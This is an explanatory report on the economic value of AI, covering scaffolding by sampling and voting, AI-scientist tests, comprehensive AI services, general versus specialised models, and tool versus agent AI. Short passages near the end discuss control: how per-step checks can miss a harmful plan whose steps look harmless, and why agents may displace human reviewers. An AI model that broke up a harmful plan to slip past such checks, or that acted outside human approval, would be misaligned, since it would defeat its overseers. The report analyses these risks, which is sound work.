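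Missing abilities could account for the rest. If an agent writes good code but chooses poor experiments, a researcher has to choose the experiments instead, and that becomes the slow step. Because missing abilities create bottlenecks in this way, the two explanations are hard to separate in practice. Their remedies differ, though, since a better model would remove a bottleneck caused by poor judgement but would do little to shorten a clinical trial.

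### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment inside a large company could do a fairly good job of separating the effect of newer models from the effect of extra reviewers and computing power. The company would keep some teams on today's model for two years and give others each new model as it came out. Within each group, it would randomly give half the teams extra reviewers and computing power.

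| Main cause | What the experiment would show | Value still to come from today's models |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Output keeps rising even in teams with the old model | Large, and it arrives with time and practice |
| Bottleneck tasks | Output rises mainly in teams with extra reviewers and computing power | Moderate, and it depends on companies widening the slow steps |
| Missing abilities | Output rises mainly in teams with newer models | Small, because most of the gain needs better models |

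National statistics can provide a weaker version of the same test. If slow adoption is the explanation, the gains of Furman's leading 10% should spread to similar companies a few years later. If those companies adopt AI just as thoroughly and still don't catch up, one of the other explanations is more likely.

On present evidence, slow adoption explains most of the gap for the economy as a whole, while bottlenecks and missing abilities limit the companies furthest ahead. Furman argues that people use only a small part of what existing models can do, so the models' value would keep growing even if they never improved. In the calculation above, the gain would be 5% of output instead of 0.8% if every employee used AI as much as daily users do. The 5% figure may be too high, because daily users probably have the jobs AI suits best, or too low, because they may still be learning how to use it.

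Furman's preferred forecast is for US labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, which would make output per hour about 10% higher after a decade than it would otherwise be. The forecast doesn't assume that models stop improving, so it is better read as a generous estimate for today's models than as a central one. A gain of 5–10% would be worth $1.7–3.4 trillion a year to the United States, several times its current annual spending on data centres, but far less than a doubling of output.

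## How far can weak models be pushed by sampling, voting and checking?

Most estimates of what today's models are worth assume that someone gives a model a task once and uses the first answer. A scaffold, which is software built around a model, can call the same model hundreds or thousands of times and keep only the best answers. This doesn't make the model more capable, but it can make the whole system far more reliable, and a few such systems have found things that no person had found.

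### Repeated sampling

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^k. At p = 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance and 500 give 99.3%. Reaching a 99% chance takes about 4.6/p attempts, so a problem the model solves a tenth as often needs ten times as many.

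Someone still has to find the one good answer among the 500. This is easy with a verifier, such as a proof checker or a test suite, and often impractical without one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) covers both situations, using models much weaker than today's. On a set of real software bugs that came with tests, an open model fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

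They also gave a small model competition mathematics problems. Increasing the attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they chose an answer without a verifier, for instance by taking the most common one, the share they got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Even a fairly accurate verifier may not be good enough if the model is rarely right. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right in 1% of its attempts, only about half of the accepted answers are correct, and if it is right once in 1,000 attempts, only 9% are. More sampling produces more accepted answers but doesn't improve that proportion.

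An average success rate also doesn't show how much extra attempts would help. A model that averages 1% across 100 problems might have a 1% chance of solving each one, in which case 500 attempts per problem would solve nearly all of them. Or it might always solve one problem and never solve the other 99, in which case extra attempts would add nothing.

### Splitting a task and voting on each step

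Repeated sampling works when the model can occasionally do the whole task, but on a long task it may never succeed. A model that is 99% accurate at each step has a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, and 500 attempts at the whole task would give it only about a 2% chance of at least one error-free run.

If the steps are separate, the scaffold can run each one several times and take the majority answer. With three independent answers, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

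| Method | Error rate per step | Chance of 1,000 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1% | 0.004% |
| Majority of three | 0.03% | 74% |
| Majority of five | 0.001% | 99% |

Making five times as many calls and voting on the answers raises the chance of success from near zero to near certainty, without a verifier. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. The leading reasoning models of 2025 could write out the whole solution for five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

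The team used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning before answering. The scaffold handled every move the same way.

1. It gave the model a written strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position.
2. It threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because those were signs that the model had become confused.
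3. It kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other.

The scaffold completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. A lead of three votes was enough because the model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. If the right answer has probability p and all the wrong answers are identical (the worst case), a vote that requires a lead of k picks the wrong answer with probability of about ((1−p)/p)^k.

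| Required lead | Chance of a perfect run at one error in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at this error rate, a task 1,000 times as long would need a lead just one vote larger.

The number of steps in each call matters far more. When a call has to produce many steps at once, two answers rarely agree in full, so the votes are split among many different answers. For a million steps at 99% accuracy and a 90% chance of overall success, Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that giving each call 100 steps would roughly double the cost, while giving it 1,000 would multiply the cost by more than 10,000.

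The team acknowledges that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, so the solution itself isn't useful. They chose the puzzle and put the strategy in the prompt to test whether a model can carry out a plan, separately from whether it can come up with one. The experiment is strong evidence that small errors need not ruin a very long task if someone has already divided it into steps that the model usually gets right, but few jobs come divided that way. The team has also tried letting the model split problems itself and vote on the best split, and reports promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

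### Search guided by an automatic score

Even when a problem has no single right answer to vote for, a computer can sometimes score how good each attempt is. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses such scores to improve computer programs gradually.

1. A person writes a scoring program and a simple first attempt.
2. The scaffold shows a language model some of the best programs so far and asks for a better one.
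3. It runs the new program, scores the output and discards anything that crashes or breaks the rules.
4. It stores the good programs in several separate groups, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach, and goes back to step 2.

Most of what the model writes can be useless, because the search discards low-scoring output. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report FunSearch's results in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, without any three lying in a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. A search typically took about a million samples from a fairly small model.

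In 2025, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch that edits whole programs hundreds of lines long instead of a single short function. They tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method requires.

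AlphaEvolve has also saved Google money by finding a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It sped up one important calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, but this shortened the training by only 1% because the calculation is a small part of the whole process. This is a small example of how bottlenecks limit partial automation.

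AlphaEvolve uses stronger models than FunSearch and needs thousands of samples, not millions, so a better model can replace much of the sampling. When Novikov and colleagues restricted AlphaEvolve to a small model, its results got worse. General models have since settled much more famous mathematical problems, but the two systems still clearly show that a mediocre model with a good way to score its guesses can beat human experts on a narrow question.

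### What will sampling cost?

All of these methods multiply the number of model calls, so they become practical as calls get cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They give the example of a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on it at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The cost of 500 attempts at one question therefore fell from $150 to 20 cents.

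The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall in prices. It adjusts posted prices for the quality of the models on sale, as statisticians do with computer prices, and finds that the price per token fell only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The data don't establish any fall in the price per completed task. Zhu tracks list prices across the whole market, whereas Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach a fixed score.

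For sampling, the price of the cheapest model that is good enough is the more relevant measure, since anyone who wants 10,000 attempts will look for that model. Zhu's figures for completed tasks also cover too few of the cheapest models to test the faster estimate. But benchmark questions are short and uniform, and the price of long, messy work may be falling more slowly. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the same money would buy ten times as many attempts after about 11 months, compared with four and a half years if they fell 40% a year.

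Neither rate applies to the checking. If a person needs ten minutes to judge each attempt, 500 attempts take 83 hours, however cheap the model is. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares how long checking takes in different fields. A proof checker finishes within seconds. A simulation of a new material takes hours and only approximates its stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and the result may still need interpretation.

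### When the errors agree

Voting fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Suppose that at one step of a long task the model gives the right answer with probability 40% and a particular wrong one with probability 60%. A majority vote of five answers is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and one such step is enough to spoil the task.

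Meyerson and colleagues looked for this problem before the main run. They put the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves to the model twice, and no move went wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted answers helped more than they had expected. When they tried to repair such answers instead, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves.

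Taking votes from different models may not correct their mistakes, because the models may share them. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers to interpret findings and propose hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the answers converged on similar ideas. They attribute this to the final stage of training, in which developers adjust models towards answers that human raters prefer. Adding a critic doesn't solve this, because a critic can only choose among ideas that some model has already produced.

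### Can a scaffold make a scientist?

Scientific research is a hard test for scaffolds because much of it offers no quick way to check results and nobody can list the steps in advance. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on tasks from eight areas of science, for a total of more than 25,000 runs. Some tasks required the agent to carry out a standard procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required it to form and test hypotheses, for example by adding reagents to a solution to identify the metal ions in it.

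The best agents scored close to full marks on the well-guided procedures, but even the strongest combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the broadest versions of two of the hypothesis tasks. The team then used Claude to label what the agents were doing at each step of their reasoning, and human experts agreed with 95.7% of its labels in a sample. In 68% of runs, the agent gathered evidence that it then did not use. In 71%, it never revised a belief, and in only 26% did it revise one because a result had contradicted it.

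The team also used statistics to analyse what made runs succeed. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation they could explain, and the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the fault.

That 1.5% is weaker evidence than it appears. Both scaffolds ran the same simple loop and differed mainly in how the model wrote down its actions. Neither took many samples and chose among them, so the figure doesn't measure how much voting or a verifier would add. The models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B) were also well behind those of late 2026.

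A second experiment supports the conclusion better. The team gave the agent part of the record of a successful attempt before it tried a task again. On procedural tasks, such as building a machine-learning model, one or two good steps were enough to improve its results. On hypothesis tasks, it improved only after receiving almost the whole solution. A good start, which is much of what a scaffold can provide, didn't help where the difficulty lay in judging evidence.

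Repetition is also less useful without a verifier. On the hypothesis tasks, the chance that an agent would succeed four times in a row was below 10%. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 6% chance of succeeding in all four of four independent attempts, but a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The user benefits from that 94% only if they can recognise the right answer; otherwise, the agent is still wrong half the time.

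Newer models did better in tests by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. For *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden laws that differed from real ones, so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering textbooks. Their scaffold, Albert, used separate model calls to propose hypotheses, choose which to test and run the experiments. GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world and all but one in a world of causal relationships. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal law but only two of the chemical ones. Neither model found more than three of the five laws in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds.

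These scores are generous, because each is the best of three runs and Albert was not penalized for proposing false laws. They are still evidence against the view that language models can only rearrange what they have read. Scores had risen considerably in six months with the same scaffold, which is consistent with the finding that the model matters most.

ARIA also varied the scaffold in another test, where Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible alloy with as few experiments as it could. Letting the models write their own code, or keep notes on strategy from earlier runs, brought "surprisingly little automatic benefit". How much these tools helped depended on the model's judgement about when to use them. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Some models wrote elaborate search programs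 that ran out of time.

People chose the problem in all these tests. Bisht and colleagues give the example of searching for better solid battery materials. Software can propose materials with almost any property a user specifies. But before the scaffold starts, somebody has to decide whether the field needs better conductivity, better stability or a cheaper way to manufacture the materials, and more sampling can't correct a badly chosen score.

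### Is a system of weak parts still weak?

Meyerson and colleagues think dividing work among many small models could deliver the benefits of superintelligence at much less risk. Each call receives only the information it needs for one step, so operators can isolate it, audit it and limit its opportunities to plan with other calls. Small models are also less likely to show the dangerous behaviour that can appear in powerful ones. The engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to provide AI as many separate services has a similar appeal.

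However, a system made of safe parts isn't necessarily safe. A narrow check on each step would catch a misbehaving call but could miss a harmful plan whose steps all look harmless. Similarly, a system can have general competence even if none of its parts do. In the Towers of Hanoi, the system stayed narrow because people supplied the strategy and defined the steps. If the software could also divide up any new problem, assign the pieces and combine the results, the system would have general competence.

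Nobody has shown that sampling, voting and checking work across a wide range of tasks, and combining the pieces of work may be the hardest part. A report by Phil Trammell, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. The evidence from science so far is also discouraging, since scaffolds have done little for models that handle evidence badly.

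How well a model performs alone is a poor guide to what a system built from it can do. By itself, gpt-4.1-mini makes a mistake about once in every 1,000 moves, so someone who had tested only the model would have had little reason to expect a system built from it to make a million moves without a mistake.

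## Do general models overtake specialised ones?

If software can combine limited models into a much more capable system, people might get most of what a general AI agent offers without building one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest account of how this could work. The report came out a month before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, and events since have supported part of Drexler's argument and weakened the rest.

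### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler describes AI as a set of services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and computing power. A service may be superhuman at its task, but it has no goals beyond that task. Drexler uses "comprehensive AI services" to mean a collection that covers everything people want AI to do. New tasks keep appearing, so the collection has to include services that develop new services.

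Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres. One AI service would interpret the request and ask about anything unclear. Others would suggest designs, build and test the scheduler, monitor it in use and improve it from feedback. The scheduler couldn't develop AI or rewrite its own code, so the hospital could test the exact system it would use.

Drexler argues that a general agent would need all the same functions as a set of specialised systems. Putting them inside a single agent makes them harder to build and inspect, with no benefit to the customer, who only wants the job done. Human organisations also divide labour, which lets a company of specialists design a spacecraft that nobody could design alone.

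A service that does one narrow task can still have broad knowledge. A translator works better with some knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, and Drexler thinks a translation service could safely have superhuman knowledge of all three.

Drexler doesn't claim that the whole arrangement would be safe. People could use the services to do harm or to build the kind of agent the services were meant to make unnecessary. He expects somebody to build such an agent unless others actively prevent it.

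Aguirre makes a similar proposal in Keep The Future Human. Several AI components and some ordinary software would work together in ways that people could monitor. No component would come close to AGI, but the combined system would be highly general and capable. People would make the important decisions. Any part that acted autonomously would need an estimate of how likely it was to fail and a good reason to believe that estimate.

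A complete version of either system would have general competence, so it would no longer be below the human level. The value of AI that stays below that level depends on how useful an incomplete collection would be and whether its parts could compete with general models.

### Can people divide the work?

In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) agrees with Drexler that AI services will probably be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But Ngo doubts that services would remain competitive after that, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can match a unified agent.

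Ngo gives several reasons.

- Many tasks don't split into separate parts. While writing the critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it constantly. It isn't clear how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay.
- People aren't good at designing the divisions. Networks that learn a whole task from start to finish often beat systems whose parts and connections people specified.
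- Different jobs use many of the same abilities. If a hundred services all need to read, plan and reason, it may be cheaper to build one system that does all three and can pick up new tasks quickly.
- Something has to coordinate the services. A coordinator that handles unfamiliar tasks needs a broad understanding of the world and has to follow plans over long periods, which makes it look much like the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

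The coordinator is the most serious problem. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, people did the coordinator's job by dividing the task in advance, but scientific work is much harder to divide beforehand. A person could coordinate the services instead, but Ngo expects companies to remove people who slow the system down without improving its decisions.

Drexler's more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes dividing the coordinator's job as well. Several competing models would suggest plans, other models would criticise them, and people would choose one. Specialised systems would then carry out bounded parts of the plan, and others would check the results. Large organisations already manage ambitious projects this way. Dividing the job addresses Ngo's worry about a single powerful overseer, but it may be slower or work less well than using a single coordinator.

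### One model for many services

Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, companies now train one large model on very broad data and adapt it to many uses, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the new task.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, explains the economics with invented figures. In his example, training a separate model for each task costs $1 trillion per model. A company could instead spend $999 billion on one general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task.

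| Tasks automated | Separate models | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The general model's advantage grows from nothing on the first task to an enormous one by the hundredth. Barnett also concludes that because only a few companies can afford the initial training, most AI systems will be built from a handful of base models and may inherit the same faults.

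Barnett still expects specialised models to stay in use because they cost less to run. If a general model costs 1 cent per translation and a compressed one costs 0.1 cents, a service that handles a billion translations a day saves $9 million daily by using the compressed model. A service that handles a thousand saves only $9 a day, which wouldn't pay for the work of compressing the model. Specialisation therefore makes most sense for common, uniform tasks, and the saving shrinks as AI gets cheaper.

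In 2023 Drexler accepted much of this. Language models had shown that one system could perform many functions, which weakened the argument that a general agent would be too complex to be worth building. General agents also seemed easier to build than before. But Drexler pointed out that a broad model is easy to adapt to a focused role, and still saw no good argument for preferring a single powerful agent.

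In *Import AI 441*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services. This fairly describes how people use AI, but the same general model now often serves as translator, tutor and programming assistant, so the success of AI services is weak evidence for the success of narrow AI.

### Olympiad mathematics

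Mathematics is a fairly clear case of general models overtaking specialised ones. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, the formal language in which AlphaProof searched for proofs. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

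A year later, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's general model Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and finished within the contest's time limit.

The two contests had different problems, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The line between specialised and general systems was also blurred. AlphaProof was built around a language model and trained on about a million practice problems that a version of Gemini had translated into Lean, and the 2025 general models had extra training in mathematical reasoning. Even so, the general models removed both main inconveniences of the specialised systems within a year.

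General models have gone much further since then. The specialised part that has lasted is Lean's proof checker, an ordinary program that still checks many of their results.

### Protein design

Protein design tests a general model on material much less like ordinary text. Designers try to create proteins that don't exist in nature, often to bind to a particular target in the body. Until recently, they did this with specialised models such as RFdiffusion, which generates three-dimensional protein shapes.

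On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes the main laboratory test.

1. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins to bind to them. For one target, it first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids.
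2. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for these shapes and helped choose which candidates to test.
3. The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them, or 10.9%, showed evidence of binding.

Every target had at least one success, but the number varied widely. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives 18 successes for one target and one for another.

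In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound to their target. This was probably an easier task, because the model started from proteins that already worked.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones in computer tests. 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026) reports some of the results. In the table below, "docking" means predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein.

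| Test | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| New binding proteins, tested in a laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion's original paper) |
| Building a protein around a required feature, on a computer | 43.7% (an unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a required overall fold, on a computer | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
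| Docking, on a computer | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The general models look better in computer tests than in laboratory experiments. The 19% and 10.9% come from separate experiments with partly different targets, so they don't establish that RFdiffusion is nearly twice as good. The computer tests also have weaknesses. RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and DiffDock-L from 2024, so neither is the best that specialists could build in late 2026. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the test that the unreleased model won. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models may have memorised some of the benchmark material.

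It is still remarkable that a general model can do this at all. But specialised models supplied the sequences and helped filter the candidates in the main laboratory test, so the 10.9% is a result for general and specialised models working together. A fairer comparison would give protein scientists and GPT-6.2 the same targets, specialised tools and number of laboratory tests. Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine.

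### Where specialised systems still lead

Predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence still requires specialised systems. OpenAI's models are weak at it, according to oaoage, although they do well at protein design. Design can be easier because the designer can choose a shape that is easy to reason about, instead of having to work out the shape of a protein that evolved.

One likely reason is the form of the data. AlphaFold's network works directly on a table of amino-acid pairs, and a protein of 400 amino acids has nearly 80,000 such pairs. A language model has to handle the same geometry through text and code. The problem is larger in weather forecasting, where Google DeepMind's GraphCast describes the atmosphere at a single moment with more than 200 million numbers, far too many for a language model to process easily as text.

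Cost is another reason to use specialised models. If a general model needed $1 of computing to predict each protein structure, a database the size of AlphaFold's would cost more than $200 million. Speed matters more in driving, because a car can't wait for a large model's output before reacting to a pedestrian.

The form of the data is probably the least lasting of these advantages. Developers have already extended language models to images and sound, and could do the same for protein structures or weather maps if enough customers wanted it. Specialised systems should keep their advantages in cost and speed for longer, since a small network that does one thing well will usually be cheaper and faster than a large general one.

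### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

The simplest way to build a narrow system, whether for safety or economy, would be to train a network only on the task it will perform. This works for some tasks, such as driving a car, which doesn't require learning from a library of text. But *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) found that this method can fail badly when a skill depends on simpler skills.

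The experiment used an artificial puzzle in which the input is a string of zeros and ones. In a simple task, the network must determine whether the number of ones in four particular positions is odd or even, but it isn't told which four of the 64 positions matter. There are four such tasks, each with its own positions, and a few extra digits indicate which one to do. In the composite task, all four are switched on at once, and the network must determine whether the total number of ones in all 16 positions is odd or even.

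Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, usually in fewer than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

The number of possibilities helps explain the difference. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that learns the simple tasks first can find four small sets of positions separately, and then only has to combine the four answers. A network trained only on the composite task has to find all 16 positions together, because it gets no credit for a partial solution.

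Networks with two hidden layers, which can calculate the simple answers in the first layer and combine them in the second, also learned faster than networks with one. Only 19 of the 40 networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task.

This is good evidence that broad training can be necessary for a narrow skill, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice, and Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived". Programming is a plausible real example, because a programmer has to understand instructions, follow an argument and know something about the business the program serves. AlphaFold is a plausible counterexample, because it became superhuman at its task by learning from protein data alone.

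### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If broad training is necessary, developers could train a general model first and make a narrow one from it. Two common methods are pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one.

Pruning would be easy if each skill occupied its own part of the network. Michaud and colleagues tested whether this was true of networks that had learned two separate composite tasks. They removed as many units as they could while preserving the first task. A little extra training could often restore some performance on the second, which means the network had not fully lost that skill. The results varied between networks.

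Training the network further on the first task, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero, separated the two tasks more cleanly. More of the network could then be removed, and the second task couldn't be recovered at any level of pruning.

They also compared the methods on more natural tasks. The first was to recognise handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a large network required less data than distillation and produced smaller working networks. Networks made by distillation or trained from scratch couldn't reliably reach the target with fewer than 25 hidden units, but pruned ones could.

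The second was to predict the text of Python programs. Michaud and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model. They removed some of its units, which did a lot of damage, then repaired the damage with a modest amount of training on Python. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned models did much better than networks trained from scratch or trained to imitate a larger Llama model. The comparison doesn't count the original training of Llama, so it applies to someone who already has a general model.

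Removing units at random worked about as well, after further training, as removing those that seemed least important for Python. The model apparently had no distinct set of Python units that the team's method could find. A developer who wants to keep only the programming ability therefore can't simply remove the units it doesn't need.

Michaud and colleagues did not test what else their pruned language models could do. A small model that is good at Python may be cheaper to run, but its narrowness helps safety only if it has lost its other abilities and can't easily regain them. The toy experiment suggests that developers might achieve this with the right penalty, but the same method may not work on a leading model.

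### What this means for relying on narrow systems

General models might replace narrow ones, use them as tools or build them. All three are already happening to some extent, and each has different consequences for a country or company that wants to rely on narrow systems.

Mathematics is the best example of general models overtaking specialised ones. Someone who had relied on AlphaProof alone in 2024 would have been behind by the summer of 2025. Falling behind is a serious problem if rivals use the better system, but less serious if the user isn't competing with anyone. AlphaFold's predictions are no less useful to a biologist when a general model improves at something else. Relying on narrow systems is therefore the greatest disadvantage in competitive fields, such as cybersecurity or finance, where whoever has the second-best system can lose.

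The policy sacrifices the least value where general models mainly call narrow ones as tools, because a person can often run the narrow models instead. Protein design may still be such a case. Scientists achieved RFdiffusion's 19% by using specialised models directly, so there is no evidence yet that putting GPT-6.2 in charge of the design produces more successful binding proteins. It might save the scientists a lot of time, though, and could let people without their training do similar work. Those advantages will grow if general models get better at choosing and combining tools.

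If the best narrow systems have to come from general ones, relying on narrow systems still requires someone to train a general model, keep it secure and decide what to make from it. A rule against training general models would then also stop the supply of new narrow models in fields where skills build on one another. It would have little effect on fields such as weather forecasting, where developers can train on the task's own data.

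A less restrictive policy would let a few developers train general models but release only narrow models made from them. Its value would depend on whether the narrow models had lost the abilities that developers meant to remove. An evaluator could test this by retraining a narrow model on one of those abilities and training a new network of the same size on the same data. If the narrow model learned much faster, some of the ability probably remained.

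## Can an AI be very useful without acting on its own?

Karnofsky proposed in 2011 that even a general AI could leave every action to people, much as Google Maps works out and displays the best route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. In this debate, a "tool" is any AI that only displays its results, however general it is. Karnofsky thought a general AI of this kind could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

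### The argument that tools lose to agents

The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees, arguing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools both at getting things done and at thinking.

1. People want results more than advice. A traveller wants to be at the destination, not to have directions to it.
2. Agents act faster than people can approve. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make each decision, the program can never run more than twice as fast with that person involved.
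3. As AI improves, the person adds less. When people and chess programs first played as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the software's suggestions. From about 2007, games increasingly turned on human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.
4. Agents learn better because they can choose what to look at, how long to compute, which data to learn from and which experiments to run.
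5. An agent can always decide not to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool at everything.

The first two steps describe today's market well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone, note in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that companies build agents because users want them and they excite investors. By 2025 Microsoft was advertising an "age of AI agents". OpenAI's researchers now rely heavily on agents, but people still do most of the high-level planning, so demand for agents hasn't yet removed people from the work.

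A reviewer improves the average result only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, and its reviewer catches half of those errors but wrongly overrules 2% of the right answers. The error rate rises from 1% to about 2.5%. Chess programs are so much better than people that a human reviewer is bound to make their play worse. In work where AI still makes many mistakes, a competent reviewer should improve the result. Even a reviewer who makes the average result worse may be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

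The claim about learning covers several things, only some of which involve acting in the world. Branwen counts "attention" as a kind of agency because it lets a network concentrate on the most relevant parts of its input, but all the leading language models use it, including those that only answer questions. AlphaGo learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, but it acted only on a simulated board. These examples show that a system benefits from controlling its own computation, but not that it has to control anything else.

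Choosing experiments well can also bring a large gain. Suppose a laboratory knows that a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the melting point to the nearest degree. If each test is at the midpoint of the remaining range, 10 tests are enough, since each one halves the range and 2^10 is 1,024. Tests at random temperatures would take something like a thousand. A tool can recommend each temperature and a person can run the test, so most of this gain doesn't require an AI to act on its own.

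The last step is true of an ideal agent, but a real one has to learn when to do nothing, which Branwen lists as an assumption. The comparison also leaves out the harm agents may do, although Branwen acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow their adoption.

### What it costs to keep a person in charge

Suppose a person can check a piece of work in a fraction c of the time they would need to do the work themselves. Even if an AI did the work instantly and never made a mistake, the person would still have to check each piece, so the speed-up could not exceed 1/c, or tenfold if c is 10%.

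A company can get more done by hiring more reviewers, but the limit on each person's output stays the same.

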